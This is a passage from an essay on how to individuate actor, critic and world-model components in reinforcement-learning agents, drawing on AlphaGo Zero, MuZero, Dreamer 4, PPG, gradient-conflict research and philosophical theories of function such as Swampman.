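But the search also complicates the graph. AlphaGo Zero builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. To decide which branch to extend, it adds the average $v$ of the positions found there so far to a bonus that is larger for moves with high $p$ and smaller for moves it has already tried often. It then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one, rather than simply playing the move with the highest $p$, so both $p$ and $v$ are upstream of the choice.

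The actor could be either the policy head or the whole search. In the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, the raw network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, while the full program had 5,185. If the actor is whatever selects the move, the evaluator is part of it. This would also be true of the original AlphaGo, even though its policy and value networks share no layers.

### World models on a shared state

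AlphaGo Zero gets the rules of Go from its programmers. MuZero, its successor, has to learn a model of the game or environment for itself. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

The representation function $h$ turns past observations $o$ into a hidden state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action $a^k$ and produces a predicted reward $r^k$ and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ produces move probabilities and a value estimate from any hidden state, including imagined ones.

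These three functions do not correspond one-to-one to the actor, critic and world model. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes the dynamics network as a surrogate simulator of the environment, which matches the world model. It compares the prediction network $f$ to the two-headed network in AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several board games, so $f$ contains both the actor and the critic. The representation network $h$ is upstream of both the dynamics and prediction networks.

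The graph also changes with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. For the current position, $p^0$ and $v^0$ depend on $h$ and $f$ but not on $g$. One imagined move later, $p^1$ and $v^1$ depend on $g$ as well. The agent applies $f$ to a different hidden state at each step, so the two steps share the parameters of $f$ but not its activations.

Whether the world model is upstream of the agent's behavior depends on how much the agent searches. On Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues normally ran MuZero with 50 simulations per search. The agent still played well with a single simulation, which meant choosing moves from the policy output alone. Its parameters were the same in both cases, but with one simulation there was no path from $g$ to the action. A dependency graph therefore describes an agent run in a particular way, not just its trained weights.

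Dreamer 3, an agent from a different family, keeps a latent state, a compact learned summary of what it has observed and done so far. Several heads use this state to predict rewards, predict whether the episode will continue and reconstruct observations. The actor and critic also take the latent state as input, but each has its own hidden layers, and so has more unshared layers than a head in A3C. They affect the latent state only through the agent's actions.

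### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, that distribution predicts how someone else's text continues. When the model writes a reply, the same distribution is its policy, because each token it produces is an action. The network has no separate heads for prediction and action, so tracing the graph backwards from the predictor or from the policy starts at the same output.

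A critic is optional when training a language model with reinforcement learning. Developers using PPO can attach a value head to the model's last layer, which gives the same graph as A3C, or they can train a second model as the critic. GRPO doesn't use a learned critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 puts the world model, actor and critic on a single transformer but restricts how information moves between them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) designed it to learn the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings. Its task was to find diamonds, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

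A transformer represents its input as a collection of tokens, each a list of numbers, and updates each token layer by layer using information from other tokens. This transfer is called attention, and designers can block it between chosen tokens. In Dreamer 4, a tokenizer with 400 million parameters first compresses each video frame. The world model, a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, then predicts the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions.

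Hafner and colleagues turned the world model into an agent by inserting agent tokens, which carry information about the current task. The agent tokens attend to each other and to all the other tokens, but the other tokens cannot attend to them. Small heads then compute action probabilities, predicted rewards and values from the agent tokens.

Denying the world model access to the task ensures that the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. A player whose task is to find diamonds is more likely to end up with one, but only because of what the player does. If the world model had access to the task, it could predict diamonds simply because the agent was looking for them.

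The training had three phases.

| Phase | Parts trained | Material |
|---|---|---|
| World-model pretraining | Tokenizer, then transformer | Recorded video, with actions where available |
| Agent finetuning | Transformer, policy head and reward head | The same recordings, with tasks and rewards |
| Imagination training | Policy head and value head | Play generated by the world model and policy |

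In agent finetuning, the policy head learned to predict the human players' actions over the next several steps, and the reward head learned to predict the rewards. The team also kept training the transformer to predict video so that it would not lose that ability.

In imagination training, the team added a value head and froze the transformer. The policy picked actions, the world model generated the results, and the reward head scored them. The value head learned to predict returns, and the policy head learned to favor actions that turned out better than the value head had estimated. The team used a frozen copy of the earlier policy head to keep the new policy close to reasonable human behavior.

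Dreamer 4 has all three kinds of connection. The actor and critic share activations, because both heads use the agent tokens. The actor and the world model share parameters, because the agent tokens pass through the same transformer as the video tokens. But the activations of the agent tokens depend on those of the video tokens, and not the reverse. Scrambling the agent tokens while holding the actions fixed would not change the predicted frames, whereas scrambling the video tokens would leave the policy with little more than its task and its own earlier tokens as input.

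The world model can run without an actor. Hafner and colleagues had a person play the simulated game with a mouse and keyboard, and the player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and rowing a boat. The actor can't run without the world model, so in this agent, showing that the world model is separate from the actor doesn't show that the actor is separate from the world model.

Imagination training also provides some evidence about how much a small head can do, because the transformer was frozen during this phase. The agent's success rates rose, with larger gains on harder items, and it reached them faster. The finished agent crafted an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. The whole improvement in behavior came from changes to the policy head, so the head helps determine what the agent does rather than only passing on decisions the trunk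 has already made.

Other results from the same experiments favor the trunk. An agent that learned to imitate human players on top of the pretrained world model did better than one that learned from scratch, and better than one built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and language that had far more pretraining. So a transformer trained to predict video contained much of what a player needs before anyone trained it to act.

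Hafner and colleagues froze the transformer in the last phase partly to save computation. They report that training all of it brings small additional benefits but requires keeping the earlier losses to preserve what the transformer can already do. An agent trained that way would have the same dependency graph.

### How common the shared design is in 2026

The December 2025 edition of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* still describes it as common for the actor and critic to share a single network with separate output heads. Its examples include Amago, which puts both heads on a transformer, and IMPALA, in which a single agent with shared image layers and a shared memory learned to play 57 Atari games. Murphy also cites Garcin and colleagues, who object that separate networks can be better, at least for simpler kinds of network, because the actor and critic need different features.

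Recent designs differ in how much the actor and critic share. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that separate transformers for the actor and critic trained stably, while a shared transformer did worse unless it was excluded from the critic's updates. As with Dreamer 4, the shared versions with and without critic updates look identical on the map. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses MR.Q, an intermediate design in which separate actor and critic modules use a common encoder trained to predict rewards, next states and the ends of episodes.

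Shared trunks are common in 2026, but researchers don't agree that they are the best choice. The largest agents may be moving toward more sharing, since Dreamer 4 and language models both use one transformer for prediction and action. If a theory of desire requires separate components, we can't tell whether an agent has them just from its size or how recently it was built.

### The structural criterion

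The graph suggests an individuation criterion: a component is whatever lies on the path to one output only. If $U(\pi)$ is everything upstream of the action probabilities and $U(V)$ is everything upstream of the value estimate, then

$$\text{actor} = U(\pi) \setminus U(V), \qquad \text{critic} = U(V) \setminus U(\pi),$$

where the sign $\setminus$ means "leaving out whatever is also in". For an agent with fully separate networks, the criterion gives the sensible answer that each network is a component. It also gives a clear answer about MuZero's dynamics function when the agent acts without search, since $g$ is then upstream of the predictions and nothing else.

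The criterion has to apply to a network's own outputs rather than to the final move. A program that searches uses the value estimate to choose its move, so if the criterion applied to the move, no part of the evaluator would lie on a path of its own. The original AlphaGo would then have no critic, even though it has an entire network for evaluating positions.

For agents with a shared trunk, the criterion leaves only the heads as actor and critic. In the 83,717-parameter agent, the actor would be 1,028 parameters and the critic 257, which is too little to choose actions or evaluate states. The value head only computes a weighted sum, so it can't combine features in the way most evaluation requires. For example, holding a key may be worth something only when there is a locked door nearby. The head can add a fixed amount for the key and another for the door, but it can't add a bonus just for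 having both unless the trunk's activations already reflect the combination.

The value head's weights are meaningful only in combination with the trunk. Suppose an engineer shuffles the 256 units in the last trunk layer and rearranges the weights in both heads to match. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the original value head would produce nonsense if attached to the shuffled trunk, because its weights would multiply the wrong activations. The head on its own is therefore not an evaluator. It may still be a separate component, just as a key is a separate object even though it is useless without its lock.

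Thinness is less of a problem for agents with larger heads. The actor and critic in Dreamer 3 have hidden layers, so they can combine features themselves, and Dreamer 4's policy head changed enough to improve the agent's play. But then whether a head counts depends on where the engineer split the network. Moving one layer from the trunk into the heads could make a critic large enough to count, even if the agent learned much the same thing.

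The criterion can also overcount components, because it counts every head as one. It would count two components in agent C from the previous section, even though that agent's value estimate is always twice its preference for moving down. It would also count a second critic in an agent with an extra head that outputs the critic's values in cents.

A defender could count everything upstream of an output as part of the component, rather than only its exclusive path. The critic would then have 82,689 parameters, enough to do the evaluating, and would share 99.7% of them with the actor. But a new head with random weights would share the same percentage with the actor and wouldn't evaluate anything.

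## Step two: trace which training signal shaped which part

Training history distinguishes a trained value head from a new head with random weights, even when both sit in the same place in a network and have the same dependency graph. For an artificial agent, this history is easy to obtain because the training code specifies every loss and every path along which that loss can change a parameter. An investigator can therefore ask which parts of a trunk changed because the change improved the agent's choices, and which because it improved the agent's evaluations.

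### How two losses meet in the trunk

A loss is a number that gets smaller as a network does some job better. The actor's loss falls as actions with positive advantages become more likely. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its value estimate and a target computed from rewards. As Schulman and colleagues point out, a network that shares parameters between the policy and the value function needs a loss that combines the two:

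$$L = L_{\text{actor}} + c\,L_{\text{critic}}.$$

The coefficient $c$ sets how heavily errors of evaluation count. (In practice there is usually a third term that encourages varied actions.)

The training algorithm computes the gradient of $L$ and moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The policy head affects only the actor's loss and the value head only the critic's, so each head's gradient comes from one loss. The trunk affects both losses, so its gradient is the sum $g_{\text{actor}} + c\,g_{\text{critic}}$.

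In a trunk with two parameters, the actor's gradient on some batch of experience might be $(1, 0)$ and the critic's $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Lowering the first parameter would then reduce the actor's loss but raise the critic's. If the critic's gradient is weighted by $c = 0.5$, the two sum to $(0.7, 0.4)$, and a gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the first parameter by 0.07 and the actor's loss by about 0.07. With $c = 2$ the sum is $(-0.2, 1.6)$, so the same step raises the first parameter by 0.02 and the actor's loss by about 0.02.

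| Update to the trunk | Combined gradient | Change in actor's loss | Change in critic's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.5$ | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.07 | +0.01 |
| $c = 1$ | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| $c = 2$ | (−0.2, 1.6) | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Critic's gradient blocked | (1, 0) | −0.10 | +0.06 |

Any $c$ between 0.6 and about 1.67 lowers both losses in this example. But the gradients change from batch to batch, and no single value of $c$ lowers both losses on every batch.

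The balance also depends on the scale of the rewards, and a loss can dominate a trunk simply because its numbers are larger. *Short-to-Long* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which several value heads share one feature and each has its own discount factor $\gamma$. In this model, a head's pull on the shared feature contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a hundred times larger at $\gamma = 0.99$ than at $\gamma = 0.9$. A second factor shrinks as the horizon gets longer, but not fast enough to cancel the first.

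### What a stop-gradient changes

A stop-gradient passes activations forward unchanged but treats their derivative as zero. If an engineer puts one between the trunk and the value head, the critic's loss still trains the value head but not the trunk, so the coefficient $c$ no longer affects the trunk. As the last row of the table shows, the actor's loss then falls by the full 0.10, and the critic's loss rises by 0.06 unless the value head can make up the difference.

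The stop-gradient prevents the critic's loss from updating the trunk directly. The critic still influences the trunk indirectly, because the agent uses the critic's estimates to train the actor.

The actor also influences the critic without any gradient, by choosing the experience from which the critic learns. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model together with a policy that decides where in an image to look. This vision model outperformed models trained on random locations, even when those models used the learned policy's locations at test time. The advantage probably arose partly because the policy chose what the vision model saw during training.

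A less drastic remedy is to edit the gradients instead of blocking one. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced PCGrad, a method for networks that learn several tasks. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other. In the example above, the actor's gradient becomes $(0.64, 0.48)$ and the critic's becomes $(0, 0.8)$. With $c = 1$, a step along their sum lowers each loss by 0.064, compared with 0.04 for the unedited sum.

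### Phasic Policy Gradient

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known attempt to keep shared features without the interference. The method, PPG, uses two networks. One computes only values, and the other computes the policy and also has an auxiliary value head, which shares every layer with the policy except the last.

Training alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, PPO trains the policy network on the actor's loss and the value network on the critic's loss, and neither loss touches the other network. After several rounds of this comes the auxiliary phase, in which the auxiliary head learns to predict the stored value targets and its gradient flows through the whole policy network. The loss for this phase is

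$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{aux}}(s) - \hat V(s))^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s),\, \pi(\cdot|s))\big],$$

where $\hat V$ is the value target and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy just before the phase began. The KL term measures how far the action probabilities have moved, so the loss rises if the agent starts to act differently. The aim is to give the policy network features that are useful for evaluation while leaving its behavior alone.

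Cobbe and colleagues tested PPG on the 16 Procgen games, and in nearly every game it needed less experience than PPO to reach a given score. They had tuned the PPO baseline's loss weighting and its number of passes over the data, so a badly chosen $c$ does not explain the difference.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied how many times policy training and value training each reused the data. A shared network trained with a joint loss normally gives both the same number of passes, and three worked best for PPO. Once PPG separated the two, a single pass was almost always best or nearly best for the policy. Value training kept benefiting from extra passes in the auxiliary phase, up to about six. From this, they infer that PPO's second and third passes helped only by giving the value function more training.

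Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that frequent auxiliary phases interfere with the policy despite the KL term. This seems plausible, since holding the policy's outputs fixed doesn't hold the features fixed.

The most informative experiment for counting components used one network instead of two. A stop-gradient at the last shared layer kept the value loss from updating the trunk during the policy phase, but the value loss could update every parameter during the auxiliary phase. The team had worried that the value head would learn badly when its loss couldn't update the trunk, but this version performed almost as well as the one with two networks.

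The number of networks and the separateness of training can therefore come apart:

| Agent | Networks | Losses that shaped the policy's trunk |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, separate networks | Two | Actor's only |
| PPG, standard version | Two | Actor's and value prediction, in alternation |
| PPG, single-network version | One | Actor's and value prediction, in alternation |
| PPO, shared trunk | One | Both at once |
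| Shared trunk, critic's gradient blocked | One | Actor's only |

Standard PPG's policy network learned a good deal from value prediction by design, even though counting networks would group it with the separate version of PPO. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that sharing features mattered more than having a more accurate critic. They add that sharing is often unnecessary when the input is simpler than an image.

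It is less clear that PPG works because it removes interference. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a value network trained on many game levels tends to memorize them. They designed a method that uses one shared network and trains the value function less often but on more data. An extra loss limits changes to the value estimates during policy training, and another limits changes to the policy during value training. The method also improved results on Procgen. Since PPG's single-network version delays much of its value training too, some of its success may come from the delay.

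### Gradient conflict in recent agents

Engineers still disagree about whether to let the critic shape the trunk. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) uses a joint loss on Atari games, with one image encoder, a single linear layer for each output and no stop-gradient. *ADAPT* (2026), which trains an agent to navigate in the dark from sound and depth readings, blocks the value gradient before it reaches the shared layers because, according to the paper, the gradients can interfere, particularly while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) also blocks the value gradient, for language agents, and uses a value head with a hidden layer of 1,024 units. The hidden layer makes sense because a head that can't change the trunk can only use the features already there.

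The clearest recent failure of a joint update is in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, where a shared transformer's performance collapsed as its gradients grew extremely large. The paper attributes the collapse to conflict between the actor and the critic, but it measured the size of the gradients, not whether they pointed in opposite directions. Overly large critic gradients alone could do similar damage.

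A Go experiment suggests the opposite. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three designs on a 9×9 board, with a critic that estimates action values. The percentages are win rates against a fixed opponent after the given number of simulator evaluations during training.

| Design | 200 million | 400 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
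| Separate networks | 61% | 85% | 89% |
| Shared trunk, separate heads | 53% | 80% | 89% |
| Shared trunk, one shared head | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Sharing the trunk slowed learning at first but didn't hurt final performance, and it took about half the computation. Sharing the head as well led to very poor performance. So in this setting the policy and the action values could share layers but not an output, even though the best policy for this method is a simple function of the action values.

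The choice of training signal also affects which features are useful. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on three simulated robot tasks, using image encoders pretrained in various ways. Under PPO, where the actor's loss helps train the encoder, every pretrained encoder beat a random one. Under EXPO, where only the critic's loss trains the encoder, only one pretrained encoder did. The paper suggests that features which predict a demonstrator's actions are directly useful to an actor, while a critic needs information about how actions affect future return. But PPO and EXPO differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation.

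Gradient conflict shows that training makes competing demands on the same parameters, but not whether those demands belong to different components. Conflict can also arise inside a single component, so its presence or absence is a poor guide to how many components a network has. Moon and colleagues compared the gradients of a value network's loss across game states and found that they agreed less the more levels the network trained on, even though all of the disagreement was within one critic. *DORA* (2026) uses PCGrad to reconcile two policy heads, one that sets a budget and one that makes selections, so the conflict there is between two parts of an actor.

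### The historical criterion

Philosophers of biology have a well-developed account of what makes something a part's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces it to Larry Wright, who proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only pumping is their function, since it explains why animals have hearts.

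Wright's formula counts too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current keeps him from letting go, his grip persists because it conducts electricity, but conducting electricity is not its function. Ruth Millikan and others therefore define a part's function as the effect for which selection preserved parts of that type. This definition allows for malfunction, since a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a critic that badly overestimates every return can still be a critic.

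Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, includes learning from feedback, along with natural selection, among the processes that can give rise to functions. Butlin applies this idea to machine learning. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes those that have the wrong ones, so a feature that training has stabilized has the function of producing the effect that stabilized it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly proposes that the function of a configuration of weights in a language model depends on its role in minimizing the training loss.

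This suggests a historical criterion for individuating components. The actor consists of the parts that training preserved because they improved the agent's choices, and the critic consists of those it preserved because they improved the agent's evaluations. The random value head is not a critic, because training never preserved it. When a stop-gradient blocks the critic's loss from the trunk, the trunk belongs to the actor, and the value head only reads from it. In EXPO, only the critic's loss trains the encoder, so the encoder belongs to the critic. The structural criterion can't make these distinctions because it ignores training.

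Under this criterion, a critic can also still count as a component after training, even if the agent no longer uses it, just as a disconnected thermostat still has the function of regulating temperature.

Not everyone agrees that training is a form of selection. Gradient descent computes a direction of improvement for a single network and moves it that way, rather than producing many variants and keeping the fittest. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) says it is less clear whether large pretrained models undergo the relevant kind of selection. Butlin concedes that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, but argues that in both cases a feature's effects explain why it is present. That seems enough for the modest purpose of assigning functions to parts of a network.

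Butlin's account of goals further complicates a theory of desire. He attributes functions to features of a system but goals to the whole system, because only the whole system interacts with an environment over time. On this view, a critic could have the function of evaluating without having goals of its own, and finding the critic would not be enough to locate the agent's goals.

### A unit that both losses shaped

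In a trunk trained with a joint loss, nearly every unit receives gradients from both the actor and the critic. Someone defending the distinction between the two would naturally reply that such a unit has two functions, just as a tongue helps with both swallowing and speech, which are still different activities. On this view, the actor and critic are overlapping sets of units that realize different functions.

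But a unit can receive a gradient from a loss without persisting because of it. In the example with $c = 0.5$, the critic's gradient contributed to the step, but the step made the critic's loss worse, so the trunk's new parameters can't be there because they improved evaluation. To establish that a unit has both functions, an investigator would need to show that its effect on each loss helped to stabilize it over the whole of training, which a list of the losses doesn't show.

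Rerunning the training from the same starting weights but without the critic's loss would help show what that loss shaped. But a small early difference can lead the two runs to quite different networks, so a unit in one may have no counterpart in the other. The comparison is better for showing that the critic's loss improved the trunk as a whole than for assigning functions to particular units.

PPG's auxiliary value head is another awkward case. Training adjusts it to predict returns, so by the criterion it evaluates. But Cobbe and colleagues use it only to improve the policy's features, and never use its estimates to calculate advantages. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it may have. A defender could similarly say that the auxiliary head's proximate function is evaluation and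 its ultimate function is better choices. But the same description fits an ordinary critic, which is there to train the actor. If we classified components by their ultimate functions, most critics would be parts of actors. A defender therefore has to count components by their proximate functions and accept that PPG has two critics.

### A pretrained trunk, later frozen

Suppose an engineer trains a trunk to recognize objects in photographs, freezes it, and then trains a policy head and a value head on top. Neither reinforcement-learning loss has ever changed the trunk. Its history gives it the function of recognizing objects, and the actor and critic shrink to a pair of thin heads again. (Dreamer 4's frozen transformer is a milder case, because learning to imitate human players had already shaped it.)

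The problem is that the trunk was given a new function after it stopped changing. Freezing alone would not cause trouble. Butlin holds that a reinforcement-learning system that can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. By the same reasoning, an actor remains an actor after its training ends.

Many biological parts have taken on new functions. Selection originally favored the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not for flying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers handle such cases by holding that only recent selection determines a part's function. That works for the penguin because selection continued to act on its forelimbs after it took to the water, but it doesn't work for the frozen trunk, which was not trained any further once it was put to a new use.

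A defender can reply that selection happened at a different level, when engineers chose the encoder for its effects on control. Engineers often try several pretrained encoders and keep the one that gives the best results, and the comparison in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* would let them do this. But they select the encoder as a whole, for an agent that both chooses and evaluates, so this history gives no way to divide it between the actor and the critic.

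Another reply is that the trunk's function comes from its design. Shea allows designers' intentions to give artifacts their functions, and the engineer certainly intended the trunk to support both heads. But if intentions are enough, functions are rather easy to assign, since an engineer could give an agent a separate critic by deciding that some block of layers was one.

### An exact copy with no history

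The standard objection to historical theories of the mind is Swampman. In the version told in *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, lightning strikes the Florida Everglades and a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson forms by chance. If functions require a history of evolution or learning, nothing in Swampman has a function, and on many historical theories it has no thoughts about anything either. Yet, as *What really lives in the swamp* puts the objection, Swampman will give thoughtful answers to all Davidson's questions.

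The equivalent for a network is a set of random starting weights that happen to match those of a trained agent exactly. This network would play just as well as the trained agent and estimate the same values, but it has no relevant history, so on the historical criterion it would have neither an actor nor a critic. When an engineer copies a file of trained weights, however, a defender of the criterion can say that the copy inherits its functions, as a chick inherits the functions of its wings, because it comes from the original by a mechanism for reproducing it.

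Defenders disagree about how to respond. Butlin accepts the verdict and thinks a swamp duplicate would not immediately be an agent. Shea agrees about the first moment, but thinks the duplicate can acquire functions soon afterward, once it begins to learn from feedback. A duplicate with frozen weights could not acquire them this way. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a middle position, on which Swampman's states gain content at once but content still depends on a structure persisting for the right kind of causal reason.

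These responses are more persuasive about meaning than about the number of components. A researcher given both weight files could measure every activation and disable every unit, and would get identical results from each. It would be very odd if one of the two agents had two components and the other had none. Cao raises a related worry about the sciences of the mind, where researchers freely attribute representations to systems based on how they work now.

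The sensible fallback is to use training history to determine what each part is for, and other tests to determine how many parts there are. The heart's history of pumping blood explains why an irregular heartbeat is a malfunction, but anatomists didn't need that history to find the edges of the heart. Likewise, a record of joint training justifies calling one output of a network an evaluation and another a choice, but it doesn't establish what the trunk learned. The same joint loss, applied to the same network, could have produced agent A, which keeps a separate activation for each job, or agent C, whose value estimate is always twice its preference for moving down.

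## Step three: measure whether the shared layers have specialized

The same training code could produce agent A or agent C, so an investigator has to look at the activations to tell which one it produced. The investigator can record the trunk's activations while the agent plays and measure how much information they carry about the game, future rewards and the agent's actions. Choosing and evaluating may require different information, and a trunk that does both might keep the two kinds separate. The best evidence about what each job requires comes from agents whose actor and critic have separate trunks, because each trunk has to support only one job.

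### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It builds on entropy, $H(X)$, which is the uncertainty about a quantity $X$. Two equally likely possibilities make one bit of uncertainty, and four make two bits. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. It equals the average drop in uncertainty about $X$ for someone who learns $Y$.

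Suppose a game has two equally likely levels, and a unit in the trunk is active in 90% of the frames from one level and 10% of the frames from the other. Checking whether the unit is active in a frame reduces an observer's uncertainty about the level from one bit to an average of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the unit and the level is 0.53 bits. A unit that was active in half the frames from each level would have no mutual information with the level.

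Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it doesn't depend on how a network encodes the information. Processing an image can lose information about the game but can't add any, so a trunk never carries more information about the level than the image it received.

### What separate actors and critics encode

Garcin and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on the 16 Procgen games: PPO, PPG and DCPG, which is Moon and colleagues' method with delayed value training. They trained each kind with a shared trunk and with separate trunks, for 25 million steps on 200 levels of each game. They also studied four continuous-control tasks in which an irrelevant video played over the agent's view.

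At the end of training, they sampled 4,096 time steps of play and estimated four quantities from the distances between nearby data points. In the table, $Z$ is the activations at one time step, $Z'$ those at the next, $L$ the level, $V$ the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and $A$ the action. The percentages are for PPO in Procgen and compare each separate trunk with a shared one.

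| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Identifying the action taken between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Telling consecutive steps from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic's activations carry more than four times as much information about the next activations as a shared trunk's do, while the actor's carry almost none. The actor's activations are better for identifying actions, and the critic's for identifying levels.

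Neither network looks like a full world model. Garcin and colleagues prove that a network's activations have the Markov property if both of the last two measures are as high for them as for the game's true states. Earlier activations then add no information about the future beyond what the current ones contain. In each network, separation raised one of these measures and lowered the other.

A critic can predict returns more accurately if it identifies the level. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, one of the Procgen games. Two levels open with scenes that differ only in their backgrounds and colors, and the agent should move right in both. But a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the opening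 scenes have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. A critic can predict this difference only by memorizing which background goes with which level, and an actor that relied on the same backgrounds might fail on new levels.

Garcin and colleagues also prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)},$$

where $Z_A$ is the actor's activations, $|L|$ is the number of training levels and $D$ depends on the range of possible returns. Cutting the actor's information about levels to a quarter therefore halves the largest possible gap. The formula doesn't imply that an actor with a lot of level information will do badly on new levels, only that it could.

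*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* proposes a training method that relies on a similar asymmetry. Each environment has an arbitrary index number that reveals nothing about its layout or difficulty. Only the critic receives this number, which it uses to identify which environment's values to fit. After training, the actor runs without the critic or the index.

The separate agents in the Procgen comparison also trained differently from the shared ones. In PPO, the separate actor made one pass over each batch of data and the separate critic made nine, while a shared network made three for both, so some of the percentages may reflect the amount of training rather than the separation. But in the continuous-control tasks, the separate actor and critic each made one pass, and Garcin and colleagues report that they specialized there too.

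### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees which parts are on the line and which one is up for inspection, and it accepts or rejects that part. Correct decisions earn more reward than mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

To put numbers on this, suppose there are three parts, each with a 50% chance of being defective. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The smallest representation that allows perfect choices has two states, "accept" and "reject". The smallest one that allows perfect evaluation of a perfect actor has a state for each number of parts left:

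| Parts left | Value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 |

The actor's two states identify the action but carry no information about the next part. The critic's count doesn't identify the action, but it predicts the next count and carries information about the level, because only levels with many parts reach the higher counts. Garcin and colleagues measured the same pattern in Procgen.

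The best critic representation can't support the best policy, because the number of parts left doesn't reveal whether the current part is defective. An actor that knew only the count would do best to reject everything. Accepting is no more likely to be correct, and it might end the episode. This actor would earn 1.355 on average, half of what a perfect actor earns. (If defects were rare, accepting might sometimes be better, but the actor would still make mistakes.)

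Garcin and colleagues conclude that a shared trunk generally can't be optimal for both jobs, but they require an optimal representation to be as small as possible. A trunk with six states, one for each combination of verdict and count, would support both a perfect actor and a perfect critic. It fails their definition only because each head could work with fewer states. The conflict comes from limited capacity, so a large enough trunk can avoid it by encoding the verdict and the count side by side. That trunk would resemble agent A, which keeps a separate activation for each job.

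### A separate critic still changes the actor

The actor's 37% gain in information about value is odd, because no value loss trains a separate actor in PPO. Another odd result is that when Garcin and colleagues gave the separate critic an extra training objective, it often affected the actor's activations in the same way as the critic's, though more weakly.

In these agents, the critic can affect the actor only through the advantages calculated from the critic's value estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered two possible effects. The critic might lead the policy to visit situations that contain more information about value, or training on the advantages might make the actor better at extracting that information from the same images.

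To distinguish these, they divided the information in the activations by the information available in the observations. A shared PPO trunk kept 89% of the available information about value, and a separate actor kept 90%. The separate actor's observations contained more of this information because the critic had changed which situations the agent visited.

Data collection may not explain everything. MICo, one of the extra objectives, arranges a network's activations so that the distances between them reflect differences in value. Applying it to the critic raised the share of level information the actor kept, from 52% to 60%, even though the amount available in the images hardly changed.

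A critic with its own parameters and activations can therefore still change what the actor encodes. If any mutual influence were enough to make two components count as one, so would an actor and critic with separate networks, or a teacher and a student. The argument from sharing needs a closer connection, and a shared trunk provides one because both heads use the same activations at the same moment. But the effect of critic training on the actor adds little to the case against counting them as two components.

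### Does separation help?

In Procgen, PPO agents with separate networks outperformed those with shared networks, even when the shared networks had four times as many parameters. The advantage therefore doesn't come simply from having more parameters.

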